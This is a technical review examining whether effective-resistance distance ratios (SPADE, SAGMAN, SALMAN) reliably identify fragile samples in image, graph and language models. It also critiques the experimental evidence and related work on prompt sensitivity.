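In SAGMAN and SALMAN, edge weights fall with distance, so a sample's degree also reflects how close its neighbours are. This preserves some local information. If the model doubles all distances, the resistances quadruple, and the ratio of 4 correctly indicates an expansion. Suppose instead that every sample has ten neighbours at distance 1, and the model scatters them and puts ten different samples at distance 1. The degrees do not change, so the ratio stays near 1 even though the model has replaced all of each sample's neighbours.

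### Graphs with a fixed number of neighbours

The theorem needs $k$ to grow, so it may not apply to these methods, which usually fix $k$. SPADE used $k = 10$ for the MNIST training images, which is below the natural logarithm of 60,000, about 11, but it used $k = 100$ for the CIFAR-10 training images. Von Luxburg and colleagues also point out that random geometric graphs are not connected if their degrees grow more slowly than $\log n$, so a fixed $k$ eventually fails as the number of points $n$ grows.

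Rupchin and Mucha (2026), in *Effective Resistances and Commute Times in Sparse Random Geometric Graphs*, examined graphs to which the theorem does not apply. They scattered nodes at random over a unit square whose opposite sides are joined, connected all nodes within a set radius, and held the average degree fixed as the graphs grew. They then fitted a formula that predicts resistance from the inverse degrees, the logarithm of the straight-line distance, and two smaller geometric terms. For 1,024 nodes, they obtained:

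| Average degree | Coefficient of log distance | Coefficient of inverse degrees | Variance explained by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.33 | 3.25 | 21% |
| 10 | 0.136 | 1.54 | 79% |
| 20 | 0.025 | 1.18 | 96% |

At an average degree of 20, inverse degrees alone explained 80% of the variance in resistance, and adding the geometric terms raised this to 96%. So resistance does retain some information about position in sparse graphs, but only a little. For two nodes of degree 20, the fitted formula gives a resistance of about 0.113 when they are 0.1 apart along one side of the square and 0.143 when they are 0.5 apart. This fivefold increase in distance raises the resistance by about a quarter, while halving the degree of one node raises it by about twice as much.

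The fit hardly changed between 512 and 8,192 nodes, so the average degree matters much more here than the sample size. Lowering the average degree has limits, because at 5 the graph is so irregular that even the full formula explains little. These graphs are also two-dimensional, which makes it easier for graph distances to reflect geometry, because current has less room to spread than in higher dimensions. Vectors from images and texts usually vary in more than two directions.

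### Neighbouring samples

In *Effective Resistance-based Germination of Seed Sets for Community Detection*, Eskreis-Winkler and Kondor (2018) used resistance to find communities in networks and defended this use against the theorem. They argued that the problem had been shown only for distant nodes, while their method uses only resistances between nodes joined by an edge. SPADE and SALMAN score a sample by averaging over its neighbours, so the same defence might apply to them.

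It helps only in part. Von Luxburg and colleagues also prove a bound for all pairs, including neighbours. In an unweighted graph with smallest degree $d_{\min}$, the resistance differs from the sum of inverse degrees by at most a fraction

$$\frac{1}{d_{\min}}\left(\frac{1}{g} + 2\right)$$

of that sum. Here $g$ is a measure of how quickly a random walk spreads through the graph, and it is close to zero when there is a bottleneck. If $d_{\min} = 10$ and $g = 0.1$, the bound allows an error of 120%, so it settles nothing. If $d_{\min} = 100$ with the same $g$, it allows only 12%.

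A direct edge can make little difference to the resistance between two nodes. Von Luxburg and colleagues' lower limit on the resistance is 0.18 for two neighbours of degree 10, and 0.2 for two nodes of degree 10 without an edge between them. Suppose a model sends two such neighbours to opposite ends of the output data. If both graphs are so well connected that resistances are near these limits, the ratio of output distance to input distance is only about 1.1.

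The average resistance between neighbours does not depend on the geometry of the data. Eskreis-Winkler and Kondor note that the resistance across an edge in an unweighted graph is the probability that a random spanning tree contains that edge. A spanning tree is a set of edges that connects all the nodes without forming a loop. Every spanning tree of $n$ nodes has $n - 1$ edges, so the resistances across all edges add up to $n - 1$. In a large graph with average degree 10, they therefore average about 0.2.

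Individual edges can still differ greatly in resistance. If only one edge connects two clusters, every spanning tree must include it and its resistance is 1. The distance ratio can therefore identify neighbours that the model has placed in different, weakly connected clusters, which is one of the more important kinds of expansion.

The scores that SPADE computes from eigenvectors may also be less affected than the ratio itself. Von Luxburg and colleagues stress that the graph Laplacian converges to a meaningful limit as the sample grows, even though the resistances computed from it do not. Resistance adds up contributions from all the eigenvectors, and the degree terms come largely from the many that describe fine local detail. SPADE uses only the few leading eigenvectors of its two-graph problem. Cheng and colleagues took the 100 edges of the MNIST input graph with the highest scores and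 measured the shortest path between their ends in the output graph of an undefended model. With $k = 10$, the path averaged 6.6 steps, compared with 3.1 for 100 random edges. Degree could explain some of this difference, because samples with few edges tend to lie further from everything else, but the scores seem to reflect more than degree.

### Pruning and corrected distances

SALMAN prunes its graphs in a way meant to leave the resistances roughly unchanged. If the resistances depended mainly on degree before, successful pruning preserves that dependence, even though it lowers the degrees and might seem to move the graphs away from the limit.

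Another option is to correct the resistances. Von Luxburg and colleagues suggest that the remainder, $R(u,v) - 1/d_u - 1/d_v$, might contain useful information. Eskreis-Winkler and Kondor mention two modified distances that others had proposed to avoid the problem. SPADE and SALMAN use the uncorrected resistance in their ratios.

Using the remainder in the distance ratio would create new problems. The remainder can be negative for neighbours. In the example with two neighbours of degree 10, it is $0.18 - 0.2 = -0.02$. When it is positive, it is often a small difference between two much larger numbers, so errors in the resistances, such as those from pruning, can easily exceed it.

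### Measurements on protein networks

Since the bounds are often too loose to show whether a particular graph is near the limit, an analyst has to measure it. *Effective Resistance and Graph Neural Network Reliability in Tissue-Specific Interactomes* does this for 24 networks, each of which records the interactions between proteins found in one human tissue. It calculates how much of the resistance between two nodes the inverse degrees fail to account for,

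$$\frac{R(u,v) - 1/d_u - 1/d_v}{R(u,v)},$$

and takes the median over all pairs without a direct edge. For such pairs the numerator cannot be negative. A value near 0 means that degree determines almost everything, and a value near 1 means that it determines almost nothing. The study also gives values for artificial graphs of about 300 nodes:

| Graph | Average degree | Median departure from the limit |
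|---|---|---|
| Protein networks (591 to 3,480 nodes) | 13 to 32 | 0.038 |
| Random graph, dense | 30 | 0.031 |
| Random graph, sparse | 6 | 0.191 |
| Ring in which each node joins its four nearest | 4 | 0.957 |
| Two dense clusters joined by a thin path | 147 | 0.998 |

In a typical protein network, inverse degrees account for about 96% of the resistance between two proteins. The departure from the inverse-degree value falls from 0.085 in the smallest network to 0.033 in one of the largest, and its rank correlation with network size is −0.955. But the larger networks also have higher average degrees, so this correlation does not show that size alone causes the decline.

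The last two rows of the table matter for nearest-neighbour graphs. The ring is a nearest-neighbour graph of points on a circle, and it is far from the limit because current can take only two routes around it. The pair of clusters is the densest graph in the table but the furthest from the limit, because all current between the clusters must pass through a bottleneck. Graphs of a classifier's outputs may have similar bottlenecks between classes, so we can't assume that they behave like protein networks. The same measurement would show whether a particular graph does, and an exact calculation took about two seconds for the largest protein network.

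The researchers then tested whether the small remainder is useful. They trained graph neural networks to predict what each protein does, and scored each protein by how far its total resistance to the rest of the network departed from the value expected from its degree. Proteins with higher scores tended to have larger prediction errors. But after the researchers accounted for the model's uncertainty, the degree and other local features, the score explained only 0.37% of the remaining variance in error. It did better than randomly shuffled scores in 19 of the 24 networks. Using the score to decide which predictions to withhold brought almost no benefit.

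This experiment tested whether resistance in a single graph predicts error. It did not test the distance ratio, which compares two graphs and could reveal a change that neither graph reveals alone. The experiment does show that resistance can retain a real signal after correction for degree and still be almost useless in practice.

### Choosing the number of neighbours

A small $k$ keeps a graph away from the inverse-degree limit, but it also makes the graph depend on a few edges or splits it into pieces. A classifier tends to gather each class into a cluster of similar outputs. In the CIFAR-10 test set, which has 1,000 images per class, the 20 nearest outputs to an image could all belong to its own class. If this holds for every image, the graph has no edges between classes, and images from different classes have no finite distance between them.

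Disconnected graphs limited SPADE's own evaluation. Cheng and colleagues scored five CIFAR-10 models trained to resist perturbations of sizes 0 to 2, but left out the models trained for sizes 4 and 8 because their output graphs were disconnected with both $k = 10$ and $k = 20$. The evaluation therefore omits the models that should have been the most robust. A larger $k$ might have connected the graphs, but scores for different values of $k$ are not comparable. For example, the undefended CIFAR-10 model's score fell from 432 with $k = 10$ to 344 with $k = 20$.

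Graphs that are barely connected can also be misleading. Suppose one edge joins two well-connected clusters in which every sample has degree 10. The resistance between a sample in one cluster and a sample in the other is typically about 1.4. The connecting edge contributes 1, and each of the four times that current enters or leaves a sample within a cluster contributes 0.1. Adding a second connecting edge elsewhere lowers the total to about 0.8. A slightly larger $k$ could easily create that edge and so reduce every distance between the clusters by more than 40%.

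This sensitivity may be why SPADE misranked some digit classifiers. Cheng and colleagues compared five versions of a small network trained on MNIST to resist perturbations of sizes 0 to 0.4, using values of $k$ from 5 to 20. With $k$ below 10, the scores did not rank the models correctly by robustness, and the model trained for size 0.4 was among those misplaced. With $k = 20$, all five were in the right order. On CIFAR-10, the order was right throughout. Cheng and colleagues recommend a relatively large $k$, such as 20. A larger $k$ makes disconnection less likely, but it also moves the graph closer to the regime in which degree dominates.

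For SALMAN, Cheng and colleagues used values of $k$ from 10 to 70, depending on the model, the dataset and the attack. With GPT-2 on MNLI, $k$ was 50 for random deletions, insertions and swaps, 70 for perturbations made with spaCy, and 20 for those made with TextAttack, a library of automated attacks. SALMAN is supposed to rank the samples before anyone perturbs them, so there is no obvious reason for $k$ to depend on the attack. If the researchers chose each $k$ after seeing which value best separated robust from fragile samples, the results would overstate how well the ranking works on new data.

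They also tested the effect of $k$ directly, for GPT-2 on SST-2. They perturbed the samples that SALMAN ranked as most and least fragile, and measured how far the model's output distribution shifted:

| $k$ | Shift for fragile samples (KL divergence) | Shift for robust samples |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.111 | 0.0000 |
| 20 | 0.099 | 0.0003 |
| 30 | 0.192 | 0.0000 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that SALMAN is relatively insensitive to moderate changes in $k$. The two groups remain clearly separated, but the shift for fragile samples almost doubles between $k = 20$ and $k = 30$, and the paper's main results for this model and dataset report the largest of the three values. The test covers one model, one dataset and less than a third of the range of $k$ in the other experiments. Someone using the ranking to find fragile inputs would also need to know whether different values of $k$ select the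 same texts, and the test does not show this because it compares only group averages.

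## Do the samples with extreme ratios fail more often?

The method's fourth premise is that samples with extreme ratios are the ones whose outputs shift or become wrong under perturbation. In most experiments, the outputs of samples with high fragility scores move further than those of samples with low scores. It is less clear whether models also get these samples wrong more often, because few experiments counted wrong answers. The direct tests of SPADE, SAGMAN and SALMAN all come from the overlapping group of researchers who designed the methods.

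### Model scores and adversarial training

Cheng and colleagues ran the earliest test in 2021, comparing whole models. Adversarial training shows a network images altered to fool it while it learns, and larger alterations, or perturbations, generally make the network harder to attack. If the SPADE score measures fragility, it should fall as the training perturbations grow. For five CIFAR-10 networks, the score with $k = 10$ fell from 432 for the undefended network to 256, 200, 171 and 79 as the perturbations grew. A random ordering of five networks would match this one once in 120 tries. The scores also fell in the expected order for four networks on CINIC-10, a larger photograph collection, and for four on MNIST, although the MNIST scores fell only from 42 to 33.

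The ratios of individual pairs did not follow the same pattern. For each network, Cheng and colleagues compared the 100 highest-scoring pairs of neighbouring images with 100 random pairs, measuring distance by shortest paths. Neighbours are one step apart in the input graph, so their distance ratio is the number of steps between them in the output graph.

| MNIST network, by size of training perturbation | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
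|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE score of the network | 42 | 40 | 37 | 33 |
| Average ratio, selected pairs | 6.6 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 7.7 |
| Average ratio, random pairs | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The selected pairs had their highest average ratio in the most robust network. If a large ratio marks a fragile pair, that network's worst pairs were more fragile than the undefended network's. This may be partly because SPADE's unweighted output graph doesn't change when a network shrinks all its output distances equally. On CIFAR-10, the selected pairs' average ratios were 11.4, 11.5, 9.7, 12.5 and 8.0, with no steady trend, while the average for random pairs fell steadily from 6.8 to 5.3.

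An experiment on corrupted images contradicted the method's assumption that a lower SPADE score indicates a more robust network. AugMix alters training images to make networks cope better with noise and similar corruption. On clean CIFAR-10 images, four AugMix networks all had lower scores than their standard counterparts, as expected. On corrupted images, which AugMix networks should handle better, all four had higher scores. For the ResNeXt architecture, the score was 294 with AugMix and 52 without it. Cheng and colleagues report this reversal in an appendix but do not explain it. The standard network may confuse the corrupted images and place different classes close together, which would lower its score. An analyst who used the scores to compare the two networks on corrupted images would then choose the wrong one.

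A high score may also reflect what the task requires. In the undefended MNIST network, the digits 4 and 9 had the highest average scores. Cheng and colleagues took this as a sign of poor robustness, because the two digits are very close in the input graph and far apart in the output graph. But the digits look alike and need different labels, so any accurate classifier has to separate them. After adversarial training, the highest scores were for 1 and 7 on MNIST, and for cars and trucks on CIFAR-10. Images of easily confused classes may well be easier to attack, but simply counting which classes the network mixes up might find many of the same images.

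### How far high-scoring samples move

In 2024, Cheng and colleagues tested SAGMAN on individual samples. They perturbed the 1% of nodes that the method rated most stable and the 1% it rated least stable, then compared each node's output vector before and after. On the citation network Cora, they used Nettack, which attacks a chosen node of a graph. At Nettack's weakest setting, the cosine similarity between the two vectors averaged 0.99 for stable nodes and 0.90 for unstable ones. At the third setting, the averages were 0.97 and 0.81.

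Each group contained only about 25 papers, and the result depended heavily on how the researchers built the input graph. When they used the original citation links, the ranking was reversed. At the third setting, the nodes rated stable had a lower similarity (0.81) than those rated unstable (0.91).

They also tested PinSage, a recommendation system, on film ratings. They linked each selected user to between one and five random new films and compared the user's ten recommendations before and after using Jaccard similarity, the number of films on both lists divided by the number on either. With one new film, the average similarity was 0.85 for stable users and 0.79 for unstable ones. With three, it was 0.83 and 0.82, and with five, 0.85 and 0.78. Stable users had the higher average at all five levels. But adding more films did not consistently reduce the overlap, so differences of one or two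 hundredths may be noise.

SALMAN's tests follow the same design, perturbing the texts with random deletions, insertions and swaps. Cheng and colleagues ran them on SST-2, a set of film reviews, and MNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by how the two sentences relate. The table gives the cosine similarity between the output vectors before and after the edits, for the 1% of texts with the lowest fragility scores and the 1% with the highest.

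| Model | SST-2, low scores | SST-2, high scores | MNLI, low scores | MNLI, high scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.991 | 0.871 | 0.990 | 0.941 |
| RoBERTa | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| DistilBERT | 0.996 | 0.940 | 0.997 | 0.965 |
| ALBERT | 0.996 | 0.828 | 0.995 | 0.871 |
| GPT-2 | 0.999 | 0.915 | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| LLaMA-7B-v2 | 0.987 | 0.916 | 0.993 | 0.984 |

The high-scoring texts moved further in all twelve comparisons, and also in all eight tests that used more sophisticated edits from spaCy and TextAttack. In those eight tests, the difference in similarity between the groups ranged from 0.011 to 0.061. For GPT-2 on SST-2 with spaCy edits, the similarity was 0.977 for high-scoring texts and 0.998 for low-scoring ones. These similarities correspond to angles of about 12.3 and 3.5 degrees, so the vectors of the high-scoring texts turned about three and a half times as far.

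This consistency is good evidence that the score is related to how far vectors move, but it doesn't establish that the distance ratio is the reason. Both groups received the same amount of editing, but the same edit moves the pooled vector of a short text more than that of a long one. If high-scoring texts tend to be short, the score could partly be measuring length.

Cheng and colleagues' BERTScore results for GPT-2 on SST-2 raise a similar doubt. BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in meaning, and it was 0.9965 for high-scoring texts and 0.9992 for low-scoring ones. If these figures compare the original texts with the edited ones, the edits changed the meaning of the high-scoring texts slightly more, so some of the extra movement was justified.

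The similarities are also hard to interpret on their own. RoBERTa's high-scoring SST-2 texts moved less than LLaMA's low-scoring ones, but this does not show that RoBERTa is more robust, because vectors are spread differently in each model's space. If even unrelated texts have a similarity close to 1 in GPT-2, as Parupudi's results suggest, a similarity of 0.998 between a text and its edited copy is weaker evidence that the edit changed little.

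### Comparisons with simpler rankings

A fragility score that takes several steps to compute should beat simpler alternatives. Cheng and colleagues compared SALMAN with two simpler rankings on GPT-2 with spaCy edits, one based on the length of each text's vector and the other on sensitivity computed from the Jacobian. The table shows the similarity of the supposedly robust texts minus that of the supposedly fragile ones, so a useful ranking has a large positive difference.

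| Ranking | Gap on SST-2 | Gap on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Vector length | −0.0033 | 0.0020 |
| Jacobian | −0.0001 | 0.0149 |
| SALMAN | 0.0209 | 0.0265 |

SALMAN had the largest gap on both tasks. Both simpler rankings had small gaps in the wrong direction on SST-2, but the paper prints these negative gaps as positive numbers. On MNLI, though, the Jacobian's gap was more than half as large as SALMAN's.

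Vector length is a weak baseline, because there is little reason to expect long vectors to be fragile. A stronger test would include the plain ratio of Euclidean distances between neighbouring texts, to show whether the graphs, pruning and resistances add anything. Ranking by output distance alone would show whether dividing by input distance helps, and ranking by the model's confidence would test the most obvious guess, that low-confidence answers are the easiest to change.

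The size of SALMAN's advantage is also uncertain. In the separate test of the collapse term, two simpler versions of the score gave gaps of 0.026 and 0.035 for the same model, task and type of edit, both larger than the 0.021 in the main comparison. Setting the number of neighbours separately for each attack may also have favoured SALMAN.

### Movement and wrong answers

Someone who relies on a classifier usually cares whether its answer changes, and the distance between output vectors doesn't reliably show this. If an edit changes the probabilities of two classes from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the cosine similarity between the outputs is 0.89, but the answer is the same. If another edit changes 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the similarity is 0.999, but the answer is different.

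In the SAGMAN paper, Cheng and colleagues defend cosine similarity by pointing out that accuracy hides changes in confidence. Such changes matter to anyone who uses the probabilities, but this argument supports reporting both measures.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* that a model's answer can stay the same while the contributions of word combinations to it change a lot. They mask words in a multiple-choice question, record how the model's score for the correct answer changes, and break that score down into contributions from combinations of words. In one example, they changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the prompt. The contribution of "lay" and "eggs" together barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, while that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. In examples where the answer stayed the same,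 60% to 80% of the important contributions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. Contributions can offset one another, so large changes in them need not alter the total. Qin and colleagues did not measure distances between hidden vectors, but a large change in those need not alter the answer either.

The strongest evidence that high scores predict errors comes from SAGMAN. Cheng and colleagues used it to choose 40 nodes to attack in each of four citation networks, and compared them with Nettack's default targets and with nodes chosen by the model's confidence. They ran two attacks, Nettack and FGA. The model had classified all of SAGMAN's nodes correctly before the attacks. The table gives the number of nodes, out of 40, that it misclassified afterwards.

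| Citation network and attack | Nettack's default choice | Choice by confidence | Choice by SAGMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, Nettack | 29 | 37 | 39 |
| Cora, FGA | 34 | 31 | 39 |
| Cora-ML, Nettack | 30 | 32 | 38 |
| Cora-ML, FGA | 34 | 28 | 38 |
| Citeseer, Nettack | 32 | 37 | 40 |
| Citeseer, FGA | 35 | 38 | 39 |
| Pubmed, Nettack | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| Pubmed, FGA | 35 | 37 | 38 |

The nodes SAGMAN chose failed most often in every row, but its average lead over the better of the two alternatives was only about three nodes in 40, and in two rows it was a single node. These attacks defeat most nodes regardless of how they are chosen, which leaves little room for one ranking to do better than another, so a weaker attack would have been a better test.

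Three years earlier, Cheng and colleagues had tried a similar idea with SPADE. To save time, they proposed computing CLEVER scores only for the ten images with the highest SPADE scores. If those images are the most fragile, their CLEVER scores, which estimate the safe distance, should be lower than those of random images. The table uses SPADE scores computed with $k = 10$ and the first of the two CLEVER scores the researchers report for each network.

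| Network | CLEVER, top ten by SPADE | CLEVER, 100 random images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.317 | 0.819 |
| MNIST, seven-layer convolutional | 0.379 | 0.721 |
| MNIST, seven-layer convolutional with defensive distillation | 0.408 | 0.865 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.049 | 68.5 |
| MNIST, small convolutional with adversarial training | 0.112 | 0.431 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 0.213 | 0.219 |
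| CIFAR-10, seven-layer convolutional | 0.141 | 0.072 |
| CIFAR-10, seven-layer convolutional with defensive distillation | 0.310 | 0.130 |

The selected images had lower scores for five of the eight networks, and one of those differences was negligible. For two CIFAR-10 networks, the images that SPADE marked as most fragile had about twice the estimated safe distance of random images. An appendix compares the top ten with the bottom ten for two other ways of building the graph. The ranking worked on MNIST digits, where the top ten had the lower CLEVER scores in all ten comparisons, but mostly failed on CIFAR-10 photographs, where they had the lower scores in only one of six.

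Cheng and colleagues emphasise the small convolutional network. With random images, CLEVER rated the undefended version far more robust than the adversarially trained one, but with the images SPADE selected, it ranked them correctly. This is a real advantage for SPADE, but the estimated safe distance of 68.5 is not credible. If it is a Euclidean distance, it exceeds 28, the largest possible distance between two such pictures with brightness between 0 and 1.

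Cheng and colleagues report that harmful prompts with high SALMAN scores got past language models' safeguards more often than random ones, but the top 1% of their 520 prompts is only about five prompts.

### The middle of the ranking

Most of these experiments compare the two ends of a ranking. A score could separate the top 1% from the bottom 1% and still put the other 98% in almost random order. This matters to an analyst who wants to check the riskiest fifth of a dataset or to declare the rest safe.

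One experiment with SAGMAN covers all of Pubmed, another citation network. Cheng and colleagues divided its nodes into the most stable 20%, the middle 60% and the least stable 20%, then added random noise to the nodes' features. They used KL divergence to measure how much the predicted probabilities changed.

| Group of nodes | Shift at noise level 0.4 | Shift at noise level 0.8 | Shift at noise level 1.2 |
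|---|---|---|---|
| Most stable 20% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Middle 60% | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Least stable 20% | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.59 |

In this experiment, SAGMAN was better at finding nodes that an analyst can ignore than nodes that need attention. The most stable nodes stood out from the middle group, but the outputs of the least stable nodes shifted only about 5% more than the middle group's at the highest noise level.

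For a different purpose, Cheng and colleagues attacked the least stable 1% of nodes, then the least stable 5%, and so on up to 20%. If the highest scores mark the most fragile nodes, the error rate should fall as the group widens. Under Nettack, it rose from 79% for the top 1% to 92% for the top 20% on Cora, and from 76% to 85% on Citeseer. A second attack, IG-attack, gave the expected decline on Cora, from 96% to 81%, but almost no change on Citeseer. The smallest groups contain only 20 to 25 nodes, so the rise on Cora may be chance. Still, the results don't consistently show that nodes with the very highest scores are more fragile than those with merely high ones.

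That experiment tested a repair. The researchers added some edges from SAGMAN's input graph to the original network, and Nettack's error rate on the top 1% of Cora fell from 79% to zero. The repair relies on how SAGMAN clusters and prunes the input graph, not on the distance ratios, so its success is not evidence that the ratios predict failure.

### Training guided by the scores

If the scores identify the samples a model handles badly, giving those samples more attention in training should make the model more robust. Cheng and colleagues tested this on MNIST in 2021 by training a network with perturbations of size 0.4 on the 45,000 images with the highest SPADE scores and 0.2 on the rest. They also trained one network with 0.4 on every image and another with sizes chosen at random from 0.2 and 0.4. Under their strongest attack, accuracy averaged over eight runs was 88.5% with SPADE, 83.1%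 with random sizes and 70.2% with 0.4 on every image.

The gain of 5.4 percentage points over random choice is the best evidence from these training experiments. But if the random method chose each size equally often, it gave the larger perturbation to half of the images, while SPADE gave it to three-quarters. The comparison with using 0.4 for every image shows that this share matters a great deal. A fairer control would have used the larger perturbation for 45,000 images chosen at random.

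On CIFAR-10, the guided network classified 53.6% of images correctly under the largest attack, compared with 51.8% when perturbation sizes were chosen at random. On unaltered images, the figures were 81.4% and 76.1%. However, only the guided network skipped the attack step for images it already misclassified. The choice of perturbation size seems to have mattered little here, since training with size 12 throughout, size 14 throughout or a random mixture of the two gave between 51.6% and 51.8% under attack. The skipping rule is therefore a likely source of the improvement, especially on unaltered images.

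Cheng and colleagues gave texts with high SALMAN scores more weight when fine-tuning RoBERTa. They combined this with ROSE, an existing method that filters out parameter updates likely to be spurious. They tested the model on AdvGLUE, a benchmark of deliberately misleading versions of standard language tasks.

| Task | Ordinary accuracy, ROSE | Ordinary accuracy, ROSE with SALMAN | AdvGLUE accuracy, ROSE | AdvGLUE accuracy, ROSE with SALMAN |
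|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.8% | 94.8% | 37.7% | 41.2% |
| RTE | 78.3% | 78.3% | 35.5% | 40.8% |
| QNLI | 92.2% | 92.8% | 44.2% | 48.0% |

Accuracy on AdvGLUE rose by 3.6 to 5.3 points without falling on ordinary texts. The improved model still scored below the 50% expected from guessing, since all three tasks have two possible answers. The comparison does not include weighting texts at random or by how badly the model currently does on them, so the gain could come from emphasising difficult examples in general.

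The researchers also report higher scores with SALMAN on a measure of how well a model's representations withstand edits to the text. On CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, they deleted the verbs, and BERT scored 0.05 with normal fine-tuning and 0.22 with SALMAN. But a sentence without its verbs is usually unacceptable, so a model that responds less to the deletion may have become too insensitive for the task.

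### Distances between equivalent prompts

Comparing natural samples doesn't show whether their ratios are related to the effects of small changes to one sample. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) measured such changes directly. They put 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets into 12 templates that ask for the same thing in different words. They then followed the hidden vectors through 11 language models from four families, the largest with four billion parameters.

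Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the vectors for two equivalent prompts at some layer, and $\pi(y\,|\,h)$ the probability that the model gives to the correct answer $y$. If the vectors are close together, then approximately

$$\big|\log \pi(y\,|\,h_1) - \log \pi(y\,|\,h_0)\big| \;\le\; \big\|\nabla_h \log \pi(y\,|\,h_0)\big\|\,\|h_1 - h_0\|.$$

The right-hand side is the model's local sensitivity times the distance between the prompts. If the gradient has length 0.1 and the prompts are 30 apart, the log probability can change by at most 3, so the probability can change by at most a factor of about 20.

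In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but the product of the distance and the gradient still rose. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart. In contrast, an image classifier that Liu and Chu trained drew images of the same class together through most of its layers.

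#### Vector length as an explanation

The results for the image classifier and the language models are not directly comparable, because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length one but used raw distances for the language models. Hidden vectors in a transformer can become much longer in later layers. If the angle between two vectors is 20 degrees, they are 0.35 apart when each has length 1 and 69 apart when each has length 200. Growth in length could therefore produce a rise like the one in Llama3.2-3B without any change in direction. Repeating the measurement with rescaled vectors would show how much of the rise comes from length.

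Vector length is probably not the whole explanation. When a later layer rescales its input, moving a long vector by a fixed amount has less effect than moving a short one. Greater length should therefore reduce the gradient by roughly as much as it increases the distance, leaving the product of the two about the same, but the product rose.

However, a rising product does not mean that the model becomes more sensitive with depth, because the difference in final log probability between any two prompts is the same whichever layer an analyst uses to bound it. A valid bound that rises from layer to layer is only becoming looser. The approximation behind the bound also requires the two vectors to be close together, which is doubtful at a distance of 70.

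#### The link to measured sensitivity

Liu and Chu then compared the average bound with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure based on whether answers are correct. A question's score is the fraction of template pairs in which the model answers correctly with one template and wrongly with the other. With 12 templates there are 66 pairs. If a model answers correctly with nine templates and wrongly with three, 27 of those pairs disagree, so the question scores 0.41.

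Within each family, models with larger bounds tended to have higher sensitivity scores. This result links internal distances to actual errors, unlike most of the SALMAN experiments. But each family contains only two or three model sizes, so some other property that changes with size could explain the correlation. The result also compares whole models, so it does not show that the questions with the largest bounds are the ones whose answers change.

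In the last experiment, Liu and Chu ran the first prompt, replaced its vector at one layer with the second prompt's vector, and let the model continue. For Qwen1.5-4B on the ARC Challenge questions, the average difference in log probability was 2.49 without the replacement. It fell to 1.66 when they replaced the vector a quarter of the way through the model, 1.06 at the halfway point and 0.73 at three-quarters. The replacement at three-quarters reduced a typical difference in probability from twelvefold to twofold. The same pattern appeared in all 11 models and all four datasets.

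Liu and Chu take this as proof that distance causes sensitivity. The experiment shows that the replaced vector carries much of what distinguishes the two prompts. But copying part of one run into another almost guarantees that their outputs will be more alike, especially if the copying happens near the end, where less computation remains. To test whether distance itself matters, one could move the first prompt's vector by the same distance in a random direction. If the output barely changed, the direction of the difference would matter more than its size.

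### Systematic shifts

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) emphasize direction in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*. They studied harmless changes, such as typing errors and different prompt formats, and argue that these often push a model's outputs in the same direction on average.

Suppose a model chooses the first of two classes when a number $M$ is positive, and $M$ is 0.2 for some input. If each perturbation moves $M$ by 0.3, up or down with equal probability, the answer changes half the time. If every perturbation moves $M$ down by 0.3, the answer always changes. The output moves the same distance in both cases, so a distance ratio does not distinguish them.

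Zhou and colleagues express this as a limit on how far an output can move. Let there be $m$ inputs with $n$ components each, let a random perturbation change each component by at most $c$, and let $\gamma$ be the output's Lipschitz constant. Then with probability at least $1 - \phi$, no output moves further than

$$C + c\,\gamma\sqrt{2n \ln\frac{2m}{\phi}},$$

where $C$ is the largest average shift for any of the inputs. They conclude that a small Lipschitz constant does not ensure robustness on its own, because $C$ may still be large.

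However, in Euclidean distance, these perturbations can move the output by at most $c\gamma\sqrt{n}$, so the average shift cannot exceed that either. As the Lipschitz constant approaches zero, $C$ does too. The bound $c\gamma\sqrt{n}$ is always smaller than the second term of the formula, so the formula is more useful for separating a systematic shift from random variation than as a guarantee. The practical point still holds for models whose Lipschitz constants are not tiny, including ordinary language models.

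Zhou and colleagues propose estimating the average shift and subtracting it from the model's class scores. They tested this on Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B, with 200 examples per task and 200 perturbations per example. They used only tasks that the models did well on without perturbations and worse on with them, so the results cannot show how common such losses are. They also found that perturbations sometimes improved a model's performance, and that subtracting the shift did not always help. An analyst who flags every large output movement would count those improvements as fragility too.

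### Model size and type

The language models in these tests are mostly small or old. The models in SALMAN's experiments with edited texts range from BERT to LLaMA-7B-v2, and many of the experiments use GPT-2, which dates from 2019. The results show no clear trend with model size. On SST-2, the gap between low-scoring and high-scoring texts was 0.071 for LLaMA, smaller than ALBERT's 0.168 but larger than RoBERTa's 0.010.

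Qin and colleagues compared 50 open models by how much the contributions of word combinations change between equivalent prompts. Larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones, and models fine-tuned to follow instructions were less sensitive than base models. Adding solved examples to the prompt also reduced sensitivity. If hidden vectors behave the same way, high-scoring texts may stand out less in a large, instruction-tuned model than in GPT-2. But Qin and colleagues also found that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, were generally more sensitive than dense ones. Many recent large models have this design, so results from small dense models could overstate or understate how much high-scoring texts stand out in large models.
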